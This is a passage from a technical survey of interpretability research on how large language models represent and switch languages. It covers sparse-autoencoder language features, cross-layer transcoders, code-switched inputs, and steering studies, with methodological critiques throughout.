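The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most features to zero. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some versions instead keep only the *k* largest activations, or zero every activation below a learned threshold.

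In Code B, the French and German averages differ by 0.3 in each of 100 units. A dictionary with one feature per unit needs 100 activations of 0.3 to represent this difference, a total of 30. A single feature whose direction has 0.1 in every unit needs one activation of 3. Both represent the difference exactly, but the penalty is a tenth as large for the single feature, so training favours it. The dictionary then has one language feature, although 100 units carry the signal.

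In a real model, neurons in all earlier layers can add to a feature's direction, so one feature may depend on thousands of neurons. A third possibility, then, is that language identity lies in few features but many neurons.

### Scoring features by language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. They used 100 sentences, each in ten languages, and gave every feature *s* a monolinguality score for every language *L*:

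$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here μ is the feature's average activation on language *L*, and γ is its average over the other nine languages. Feature 13788 in layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model averages 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean, 2.0 on Thai and less than 1 on the rest. Its score for Chinese is 16.5 − 1.1 = 15.4. Shared characters could explain the Japanese value, but not the Korean or Thai ones.

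For most languages, the top feature in a layer scored far above the others, though some languages also had a second high-scoring feature. The score measures a difference in average activation, so a feature that averaged 40 on Chinese and 20 on other languages would outrank feature 13788 despite being much less selective.

To test whether the model depends on these features, Deng's team removed a language's top two features in one layer at a time. They subtracted the hidden state's component along each feature's direction, much as Srivastav removed the language axis. The loss rose much more in the target language than in the others, by an amount that varied widely between layers. Because the subtraction also removes anything other features contribute along the same direction, the result shows only that the model depends on the direction, not that it depends on the feature as the autoencoder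 defines it.

In some layers of the smaller Gemma model, removing two French features together raised the French loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, which the team calls synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects only added up. As with the extra damage from patching two groups of language neurons together, each feature may compensate for the other's removal, or loss may just not grow in proportion to the damage. Some of these features were also not exclusive to French. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and the Spanish loss also rose.

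The team also used the features to detect where to steer. They built a plain steering vector from a difference of averages, but added it only at tokens where the source language's top features were active. In Llama-3.1-8B, this version, applied in three layers, made the model continue a text in another language 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% for the plain vector in one layer. It also usually did less damage to other languages. *SASFT*, by Deng, Wan and colleagues, later used such features to guide fine-tuning aimed at reducing unrequested language switches.

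### A foreign noun at the end of a sentence

A "Spanish feature" might only detect Spanish words. To check, Deng's team had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how strongly the language features activated on that noun, with and without the words before it.

A French or Korean noun on its own barely activated the Spanish features. After a Spanish sentence, it activated them more, though less than a Spanish noun did in the same place. Features for the noun's own language were weaker after Spanish words than on the noun alone, as with French features on a French noun. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

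The same word produced different activations in different contexts, so these features can't be simple word detectors. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model treats the foreign noun partly as a Spanish token. The activations may instead reflect the model's prediction of the next word, which it also makes from the noun's hidden state. After a Spanish sentence, the next word will probably be Spanish, so a feature that promotes Spanish output would become active at the noun, whatever the noun's language. The larger shifts in deep layers fit this explanation well.

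The experiment is small, and it doesn't separate the effect of Spanish from the effect of having any preceding text. A noun on its own comes at the start of the text, where the model has almost no context. Putting a French sentence before the French noun would show how much of the drop in the French features is due to Spanish.

### How few features are enough

*LangFIR* identifies a language's features using text in that language alone. The researchers pass 100 sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and keep the features that are active in every sentence. Many of these respond to spaces or punctuation, which occur in any language. The researchers therefore run random token sequences through the model and discard every feature that these activate just as consistently. Fewer than five features per language remained in the layer they examined, about nine tenths of the way through the model.

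The strongest remaining feature was active on its own language and almost inactive on the other four tested. Removing the top two features raised the loss substantially only in the target language, and more in late layers than in early ones. Decoding a few features back into a vector and adding it to the hidden state also steered translations into 12 languages. This method scored higher than the best rival methods on accuracy multiplied by BLEU, averaged over three models. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses the same decoding step to help models answer questions in the target language.

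The count is small partly because the filter keeps only features that appear in every sentence. It would exclude a feature for the French subjunctive, however important that feature was to French. Lowering the requirement to 80% of sentences hardly changed the count, but this threshold would also exclude a feature for a single construction. The features that pass are the dictionary counterparts of the context neurons in Pythia, which stay active through a whole passage.

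Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features. They used autoencoders trained on the output of each feed-forward block in Llama-3.2-1B, with about two million features in total. A feature counted as specific to a language if it met three conditions:

- It was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens.
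- It was active in at least 98% of that language's examples.
- Its firing rate in every other language was less than half as high.

This left 540 features for 15 languages, an average of about two per language in each of the 16 layers, though most were in the middle and late layers. Nobody fixed this total in advance, whereas LAPE's 1% of neurons comes from a setting, so the total is more informative about the model. However, the third condition is loose, because a feature active on 60% of French tokens and 29% of Spanish ones would still count as French.

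Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. Some descriptions concerned subject matter, such as King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and one Turkish feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages. But the King Sejong feature is active in 98% of Korean examples, so it must respond to more than that subject. The team acknowledges that descriptions based on the strongest examples miss what a feature does in ordinary text.

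Subtracting a language's features at every token raised perplexity mainly in that language, and affected other languages less than the same treatment of LAPE's neurons did. Counting active features identified a text's language almost as well as fastText, a standard language identification program, while counting active neurons did poorly. In Gemma 2, however, features and neurons identified languages about equally well, so features aren't better in every model. Part of the reason may be that Llama's autoencoders were trained on multilingual text and Gemma's mainly on English.

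### The dictionary's own training text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* tests how the mix of languages in an autoencoder's training data affects steering. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained one set of autoencoders on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia text from 21 languages in equal parts, with the same settings and total amount of text. In Gemma, steering with the multilingual set gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries than steering with the English-only set. In Llama, the gains in quality were smaller, and control of the output language was about as good with either set.

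The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer before any steering. In each layer, the researchers compute one vector per language (its average minus the average of the others) and correlate all the vectors with each other. If $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, then

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

The first number measures how much the vectors share a common direction, and the second measures how much they differ. The rule picks layers where the two are equal. If all pairs of the 21 languages had the same correlation, the two numbers would be equal at a correlation of about 0.48.

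The rule selects layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma, though the researchers describe the halfway threshold as a working definition. Steering Llama into another language worked best at layers 13 to 15, but steering it towards the language of the prompt worked better at later layers. Without using a dictionary, Qian and Scherrer found that exchanging hidden states could switch the same Llama model to English from layer 13.

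By this measure, Llama Scope separated languages less well than the raw hidden state did in every layer, and steering with it was almost entirely ineffective. Yet *LangFIR* steered the same model successfully by decoding a handful of features selected from the same published dictionaries. A dictionary can therefore contain a few good language features and still represent language poorly overall. The results probably differ because the other study averages over all the features, including thousands that have little to do with language.

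### From states to steps

An autoencoder breaks a hidden state into parts, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output, using sparse features in between. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers together, and a feature that reads at one layer can write to that layer and every later one:

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{enc}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}$$

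Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward block in layer ℓ, $z_\ell$ contains the features computed from it, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the block in layer ℓ′. The training loss is the sum of the errors in all layers and a penalty on active features.

Researchers can then replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, keep the model's own attention pattern, and add the remaining error as a fixed term. This lets them calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

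### Models with a known mix of languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so that they could control the data. The training data for four 12-layer models was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model's data contained no English. For each feature, they counted the sequences in each language that activated it and calculated the entropy across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons.

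In all five models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model trained without English peaked in layers 5 and 6, like the others. Shared middle layers therefore don't require a dominant language, which is strong evidence that they aren't just a by-product of English-heavy training. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar rise in the middle. Models with only four layers did not, so the pattern may require a minimum depth.

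In the late layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. They mostly did not fire at the beginning of a sequence, where a few letters could still be English, French or German. The graphs linked these late features to early features and to the tokens themselves. When the team zeroed one language's late features and added another's, words in the second language rose sharply in the ranking. Getting the right word to rank first usually required changing other features as well or searching for the right intervention strength, so the late features control much, but not all, of the choice of language.

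Harrasse and colleagues' figures for feature overlap between languages need caution. They report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages were also English features, but they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can meet this condition for two languages only if each accounts for exactly half of those sequences, so the stated definition can't have produced such a large overlap.

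### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary of 30 million features. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and features for the idea of an opposite together activated features for "large". Other features, for an opening quotation mark in a particular language, tracked which language to use. Together with the features for "large", they led the model to produce a word in that language, such as the French *grand*.

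The team changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the language features in the first few layers changed the output language and left the rest of the calculation intact. Dumas's team had separated language from meaning by exchanging entire hidden states, whereas this team exchanged only selected groups of features. However, the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activation before the answer changed.

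Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. In a broader test, the team compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. In an informal follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the last sentences of translated English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so stray activations probably don't explain the increase.

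Lindsey and colleagues describe English as Haiku's default. The shared "large" features push more strongly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in other languages. The English quotation-mark features work largely by suppressing features that would favour other languages.

Dictionaries find little for English. In *LangFIR*, removing the English features had almost no effect, and Harrasse's team found fewer frequent features for whichever language dominated training. This may be because these methods look for features that are *more* active on English, so they will miss it if a model represents English partly through the absence of other signals. Likewise, in the distribution-aware study, the neurons that mattered most for switching away from English had low activity on English and were active on other languages. *LangFIR*'s filter may add to the problem. It discards features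 that random tokens activate, which will include English features if the vocabulary contains many English word pieces.

### Three ways to choose the features

*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares three ways of selecting language-controlling features from cross-layer transcoders: by how strongly they activate on a language, by how often they do, or by descriptions that a language model wrote. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B across seven languages, the features selected by each method could change the output language. Selecting by frequency worked best overall, which is consistent with the frequently active late features that Harrasse's team found.

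The researchers also ablated features to test how redundant language control is, and they interpret the result as a sign that the models' representations diverge. Several differently chosen sets of features can each switch the language, so success with one set is no better evidence of where the model stores language information than it was for neurons.

### Does the method assume its answer?

Sparse dictionaries are trained to describe activations with few active features, so finding few language features may reflect this training more than the model. The example of code B shows that this objection is partly right, since we can't infer from the number of features how many neurons carry the signal.

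Deng's team and *LangFIR* both found that removing a feature from the original model can harm one language and spare another. Nothing in the autoencoder's training, including the sparsity penalty, forces this result, so the directions matter to the model itself. Differences between average activations, which involve no sparsity penalty, also yield single directions that control the output language.

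Sparse dictionaries that activate few features at a time can still activate many in total. For Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used autoencoders with about 100 active features per token in each layer. When the researchers compared two versions of an input, between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed per example. They also had to add the reconstruction error back to reproduce the model's original outputs. Any language information in that error would be missing from the features.

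Features may not always give a more compact description than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The parents…", which should continue with *are* and not *is*. The researchers could reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly by keeping about 200 neurons and fixing the rest at their averages. This made neurons about as compact a description as autoencoder features. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output as their "neurons", and those required about 100 times as many units. The task is English grammar, so the result doesn't show that language identity also fits into 200 neurons. It does mean that finding a compact set of features doesn't prove that the neurons involved are widely spread.

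Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps in a computation. Suppose layer 5 detects French, layer 12 turns that into a signal to answer in French, and layer 20 uses the signal to promote French words. A transcoder feature that reads at layer 5 can write directly to layers 12 and 20. If the three steps always occur together in the training text, that one feature reproduces the outputs of both later layers, and the graph shows no link between layers 12 and 20. Training encourages this shortcut because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

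Lindsey's team calls such errors mechanistic unfaithfulness and treats changes in the model's actual output as the most important check. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap of output language in Haiku is therefore better evidence than the arrows in the graph. The late language features that Harrasse's team found are also fairly safe from this objection, since the shortcut favours early features over late ones.

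Crosscoders, a related method, learn one set of features from many layers at once. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers drive the average crosscoder feature, even though its weights are spread evenly over all of them. Many of these features detected surface patterns such as digits. The result about layers shows that weights spread over many layers are poor evidence that a feature draws on all of them, though it doesn't transfer directly to cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from a single layer by design.

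Counting the neurons that produce each language feature would do more to show whether the signal is distributed than training another dictionary would. A neuron's contribution to a feature is the part of its output that lies along the feature's direction. For the features that Andrylie's team found, all the contributions come from neurons in one feed-forward block, so the count would be easy. The participation ratio of these contributions gives the effective number of neurons involved. A ratio of 10 would mean that a few neurons produce the feature, while a ratio in the thousands would mean that the feature summarizes a distributed signal.

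## Inputs that mix two languages

In ordinary French text, the words and the grammar are both French, so an experiment on such text can't show which of them a model relies on. Code-switched text separates these cues by putting, for example, English nouns in Korean grammar or the reverse. Researchers can then check which language the model's activations resemble more. Deng and colleagues found that a foreign noun's language features shift with the words before it. Two other studies examine mixed input more fully, one by ranking single neurons and the other by comparing averaged hidden states.

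### Neurons that recognise mixed text

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) studied the multilingual model Aya-23-8B in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* They used 998 translated sentences with French or Chinese as the base language, and paired each base with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Korean. A program replaced a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in each sentence with entries from a dictionary made with Google Translate. At 50%, one Chinese sentence became "World bank希望传播这一理念" ("World bank hopes to spread this idea").

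For each mixture, they then scored each neuron by how well it separated mixed from unmixed texts, using the average precision method of Kojima and colleagues. In all ten mixtures, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons lay mostly in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp spike in layer 31, the last. The lowest-scoring neurons, which are less active on mixed text, also clustered in the final layers.

On average, two mixtures with a Chinese base shared 332 of their 1,000 neurons, two with a French base shared 138, and one of each shared 83. Trinley's team conclude that the base language matters more than the language mixed into it. However, French–Korean and Chinese–Korean shared 411 neurons, and French–Japanese and Chinese–Japanese shared 396, so the added language can matter just as much. A neuron that detects mixing in general would appear in all ten sets, and the average overlap of 83 between sets with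 different bases means that few of these neurons can do so.

### What the mixing neurons may be detecting

The team calls the neurons it found "code-mixing neurons" rather than language neurons because the task was to distinguish mixed text from unmixed text. A neuron that is active on all French text would be bad at this, since French appears in both groups.

The task may not isolate mixing either. Replacing words at random breaks the grammar, and a dictionary that ignores context sometimes gives the wrong meaning. In a manual check of four mixtures, 4.8% to 8.9% of the words had wrong translations. Some of the neurons could therefore be responding to ungrammatical or surprising text. That would fit their position near the output, because the model can't predict the next word's language when replacements are random. Trinley's team give a related explanation, that the last layers resolve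 which language to write. A useful control would be French sentences with random words replaced by other French words, since neurons that also respond to those sentences aren't detecting a second language.

### Mixing rate and the comparison with Llama 3

The researchers link the late cluster to Aya's balanced multilingual training, since Kojima and colleagues had found language neurons in the first layers of older models too. But the researchers ranked neurons only in Aya, so they can't show that Llama lacks the same cluster. Gurgurov and colleagues found Llama 3.1's ordinary language neurons mainly in the upper layers, even though that model was trained mostly on English.

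A second method did cover Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Aya and a Chinese version of Llama 2. It recorded only whether each neuron was active, selected the neurons that accounted for 90% of all activity on each mixture, and measured how much these sets overlapped. French-based mixtures overlapped more than Chinese-based ones in most layers of all three models, the reverse of the ranking's result. The differences were very small, averaging 0.006 in Aya and 0.004 in Llama on a scale from 0 to 1. Aya's first layer, where the difference was 0.101, accounted for about half of its average over 32 layers. Most of the French-based mixtures use only Latin letters, so shared word pieces could explain this difference. Recording each activation only as on or off discards its strength, which may be why the two methods gave opposite results.

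The overlap between French-based mixtures stayed about the same at all three mixing rates, while the overlap between Chinese-based ones fell as the program replaced more words. All three models got worse at translating the sentences into English as the rate rose, though Aya declined least. Aya and Llama translated Chinese mixed with Japanese or Korean better than Chinese mixed with English, even though the English words needed no translation. Chinese shares vocabulary with Japanese and Korean, which presumably helps.

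### Measuring which language a mixed question resembles

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four versions of each factual question, using 955 English questions and nine other languages. The first version is in English, such as "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?", and the second is a translation into another language, such as Korean. The other two mix the languages. "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" puts the Korean title in an English sentence, and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" puts the English title in a Korean sentence. The mixed versions come from the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), which prompted language models to mix the languages naturally while preserving one language's grammar.

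In each layer ℓ, they averaged the hidden states over the question's tokens. This gives a vector $e_\ell$ for the English version, $t_\ell$ for the translation and $m_\ell$ for a mixed version. Their measure, anchor bias, simplifies to

$$AB_\ell = \frac{\cos(m_\ell, e_\ell) - \cos(m_\ell, t_\ell)}{1-\mu_\ell}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The anchor bias is positive when the mixed question is closer to the English version and negative when it is closer to the translation. The term $\mu_\ell$ is the average cosine between unrelated questions, which is about 0.87 in Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the range from 0 to 1 is therefore unused, and the division corrects for this. For example, cosines of 0.97 and 0.94 differ by 0.03, which gives an anchor bias of 0.03/0.13 = 0.23.

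The table gives averages over ten models. Anchor bias is measured over the upper half of the layers, and F1 measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer.

| | English frame | Other language's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor bias | +0.246 | −0.320 |
| Layers in which the question is closer to English | 75.9% | 36.2% |
| F1 (14.8 for the English question, 6.7 for the translation) | 11.3 | 8.7 |

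Every model had a positive bias with the English frame and a negative one with the other frame. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored about +0.26 and −0.21. The average bias away from English is larger than the average bias towards it only because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored −1.011 with the non-English frame. Without that model, the averages are nearly equal in size, at +0.250 and −0.243.

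The two kinds of mixed question differ little in the early layers and increasingly in deeper ones. The lean towards the other language is strongest in the last 30% of layers.

Questions mixed with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, stayed closer to English under both frames, while those mixed with Korean, Bengali or Marathi leaned away from English under both. But in all nine languages, the English frame gave a higher value than the other frame.

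### Token share, source language and script

English tokens also made up a larger share of questions with an English frame (59%) than of those with the other frame (40%). Since anchor bias compares averages over tokens, a higher share of English tokens would probably raise it regardless of grammar. Park's team therefore repeated the comparison on questions with more even shares. The figures below are gaps between the two frames, calculated separately for this test, and are larger than the table above would suggest.

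| English share of tokens | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| 35–65% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 40–60% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 45–55% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The gap never disappears, which is evidence that the grammatical frame has an effect. But the gap shrinks by about 70% when the two languages have nearly equal shares of the tokens, so the headline figures probably reflect the number of English tokens more than grammar.

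The effect also occurs with other languages in place of English. With Spanish, the gap averaged 0.541 over four models. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the gap was 0.52 with English and between 0.28 and 0.36 when Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese replaced it.

A control for script used 49 mixed Hindi–English questions, with the Hindi written once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters. The gap rose from 1.08 with Devanagari to 3.74 with Latin letters. If anchor bias depended only on script, writing everything in Latin letters should have shrunk the gap. The test was small and covered only one model, but script alone can't explain the result.

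### Words or grammar?

Another test, in an appendix to the same study, separates the effect of words from that of word order. A language model rearranged English questions into Korean word order and Korean questions into English word order without changing the words. On the scale below, the ordinary English question scores +1 and the ordinary Korean question scores −1.

| Version of the question | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
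|---|---|---|---|
| English words, Korean order | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.804 |
| Mixed, English frame | 0.313 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Mixed, Korean frame | −0.606 | −0.641 | −0.627 |
| Korean words, English order | −0.765 | −0.910 | −0.954 |

Word order changes the size but not the sign, which depends on the vocabulary. In Llama, reordering moved the English question by 0.31 and the Korean one by 0.09, while the two mixed versions lie 0.67 apart. If order has a similar effect in mixed questions, it accounts for between 13% and 46% of that distance. This range may overstate the effect of Korean order, because an English sentence in that order is also ungrammatical. The team didn't test a random order, which would show how much any scrambling moves the hidden state.

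Grammar may still matter a good deal, because a grammatical frame includes function words as well as word order. In "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?", the particle 를 marks the object, but this test counts it as Korean vocabulary. The models may be responding to such words more than to word order. A fairer comparison would swap only function words, then only content words, and keep the number of tokens in each language fixed.

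Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, found that models are sensitive to function words in mixed sentences. They collected up to 1,000 naturally occurring mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and made a slightly altered version of each sentence. Bilingual people preferred the originals for every language pair. Larger models more consistently gave the original a higher probability, and the difference in probability was largest when the alteration involved function words. These probabilities don't show which units in the models are responsible.

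*Separating Syntax from Language* adds causal evidence that word order and vocabulary are separate inside a model, though from translation prompts. In one example, Llama 3 8B has to translate "the green car" into French, so the next word should be *voiture* ("car"). The researchers replaced the hidden state in one layer with the state from a prompt that translates "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first:

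| Layer of the exchange | Predicted word |
|---|---|
| Before 14 | *voiture* (French, "car") |
| From 14 | *verte* (French, "green") |
| From 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") |
| From 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") |

At layer 14, the exchange gave the model Dutch word order with French vocabulary, much like a code-switched sentence. Word order came before language in eight of nine combinations of model and construction, although exchanges that changed only the word order usually had a modest effect. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, exchanging one attention head in the critical layer raised the probability of the new word order without much favouring either language. Part of the frame's effect may therefore depend on attention heads, which a ranking of feed-forward neurons leaves out.

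### Pulling a mixed question towards English

Park's team built a steering method on anchor bias, called CANVAS. The model reads the question once, and the method averages the hidden states of the English tokens in each of the last 30% of layers. Call this average $c_\ell$. The model then reads the question again, and the method moves each token $h_\ell$ of the other language part of the way towards the average:

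$$\tilde h_\ell = (1-\alpha)\,h_\ell + \alpha\,c_\ell$$

α ranges from 0.05 to 0.75 and is larger when less of the question is in English. When asked in mostly Korean what year a fire damaged Istanbul's Süleymaniye Mosque, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2019 without steering and 1660, the correct year, with it. In another case, steering changed the correct answer, 2018, to 2017.

Average F1 over four kinds of mixed question rose a little in all 13 models tested. It went from 6.21 to 7.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.96 to 13.61 in Llama-3.3-70B, but the rise from 12.89 to 13.20 in Llama-3.1-70B was not statistically significant. The gains don't come only from bringing the question closer to the language of the answer, since Qwen3.5-9B also improved slightly when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish.

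A set of controls on Qwen3-30B-A3B makes it less clear why steering works:

| Change to the hidden states | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 |
| Random direction of the same length | 8.18 |
| English average from an unrelated question | 8.65 |
| CANVAS | 8.75 |

A random direction gave about 70% of the improvement, and the English tokens of an unrelated question gave about 95%. Weakening the other language's tokens may therefore produce much of the improvement by itself. In the main test, the random control wasn't matched for length in the same way and raised this model's score by only 0.02, so the benefit of a random change depends heavily on its size.

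Anchor bias also doesn't fully explain why mixed questions are harder. Questions in which a language model had switched words at random had an average bias close to zero (−0.026), but their F1 was still 5.2 points lower than for the English question. F1 fell by only 3.5 points for questions with an English frame.

### Mixed text that people wrote

Most of this evidence comes from sentences generated by programs or language models. The CANVAS study also includes a benchmark of conversations that people wrote in mixtures such as Indonesian and English or Hausa and English. Steering raised accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 2.6 points for two-language conversations and 1.1 points for three-language ones.

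Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, assembled 21,139 sentences that mix Hindi and English, largely from social media, each with an English and a Hindi version. They tested encoder models, including multilingual BERT, by measuring how often a sentence's vector was closest to its counterpart's among 11 candidates. Given an English sentence, multilingual BERT matched it to the Hindi version 72.3% of the time but to the mixed version only 55.7%, even though the mixed version usually shared some of its words. The models represented mixed text as closer to English than to Hindi, and these representations depended more on the English words than on the Hindi ones.

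The mixed sentences use Latin letters and the Hindi ones use Devanagari, so the closeness to English could partly reflect the alphabet. The study also didn't look for individual neurons.

A prompt can also mix languages between sentences. *LinguaMap* gave Qwen-3-32B questions in six languages. When the instructions were in English rather than the question's language, the share of answers in the question's language fell from 45.17% to 8.35%, while accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%. The logit lens showed the question's language becoming more prominent after layer 55 when the instructions matched it, but never recovering when they were in English. The model may simply have taken the English instructions as a cue to answer in English.

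### Why the two studies don't settle the question

Trinley's ranking identifies single neurons, but the team didn't change any of them, so the model may not depend on them to process mixed text. Park and colleagues did change hidden states, but their measure averages over all tokens and compares all coordinates at once. An anchor bias of −0.320 could come from a few neurons with large effects or from thousands with tiny ones.

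Mixture-of-experts models allow a slightly finer measurement because they divide each feed-forward block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and choose a few of them for each token. In three such models, the experts chosen for a mixed question were more like those chosen for the version in its frame's language. Across questions, this difference in expert choice had a correlation of 0.70 with anchor bias. The models therefore send tokens through partly different units depending on the frame, though each expert still contains many neurons. As with anchor bias, some of the difference must come from the number of tokens in each language.

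Researchers would have to remove the top mixing neurons and measure anchor bias again to connect the two lines of work. They could patch increasing numbers of these neurons with their average activations over mixed and unmixed text, and compare the results with patching random neurons from the same layers. As with the ablation curves for single languages, the number of neurons needed to close the gap between the frames would show how localised the signal is. If anchor bias did not change, the mixing neurons would have little to do with which language a question resembles.

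Such a test would have to include neurons from the middle layers, because anchor bias in a 32-layer model averages over layers 16 to 31, and a neuron in layer 31 can affect only the last of these. A neuron that is equally active under both frames adds the same vector to both hidden states, so it can't do much to separate them. It would be better to select neurons whose activation differs most between the two mixed versions of the same question, matched for the number of English tokens.

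The closest existing result concerns mixed-language output. Verma and colleagues switched off a set of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that LAPE had selected for both normal and shuffled Hindi sentences. In the examples they show, the model then combined two scripts within a word and abruptly changed language. Switching off the same number of random neurons did not cause this mixing within words. The selected neurons help keep the output in one language, but nobody has tested whether they affect how the model processes a mixed prompt.

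### What training on mixed text changes

Training on code-switched text can make a model's hidden states for a sentence and its translation more similar. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. For some of the models, they first used a language model to translate some of the words or sentences within the documents. They then checked whether a sentence's translation had the most similar hidden state among 997 candidates. Between English and Chinese, it did 61.4% of the time with code-switched training and 5.5% of the time without it.

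Inserting random foreign words had no such effect, so the mixed text has to make sense. The improvement lasted even when the final stage of training used only unmixed documents. Words that never appeared in a foreign sentence still moved closer to their translations, about 70% as much as the words that did. This suggests that training brought the languages together more broadly, not just one word pair at a time.

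Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, used a bilingual dictionary to replace about 10% of the words in the training text of similar small models, with less favourable results. English and Dutch moved closer together, with little change in language ability. In the English–Chinese models, the structure of the Chinese representations changed greatly, and Chinese scores fell by 3.7 to 4.1 points on tests without further training. Replacing only nouns, verbs and adjectives did not prevent the loss. Some of the damage may have occurred because the dictionary ignores context, unlike the language model that Rooryck's team used. But the same method did little harm to Dutch, so the distance between the languages probably matters as well.

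Mazumder and colleagues found that in encoders with extra training on Hindi–English text, mixed sentences were closer to English ones, but English and Hindi had moved apart. Alignment was best in a model whose extra training had included Hindi in Devanagari, and there mixed text lay between the two languages.

All three studies compare whole vectors, so they don't show whether closer languages share more neurons. Rooryck and colleagues have published their models, each with only about 37,000 feed-forward neurons. Running LAPE on them with a fixed entropy cut-off would show whether code-switched training reduces the number of language-specific neurons or leaves them in place while the rest of the representation changes.

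## Models that switch language without being asked

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a model's output language by changing its activations. Models also sometimes switch language without any intervention, for example by answering a Turkish question in English. Researchers can study these failures by looking for what differs inside the model when they occur and testing which changes restore the right language.

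### How often models use the wrong language

In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of prompts in 15 languages that tests whether a model answers in the language the user wants. A program identifies the language of each line of the answer. One score is the share of lines in the right language, and a stricter one is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language.

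In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave Llama 3 (8B) benchmark prompts that should be answered in the language of the question. The model answered entirely in the right language 36.5% of the time overall, 99.5% of the time for English prompts and 8% for Hindi prompts. A version further trained on multilingual conversations reached 96.8%, and Llama 3.1 (8B) was also nearly perfect. A small model can therefore pass this part of the benchmark with enough multilingual training.

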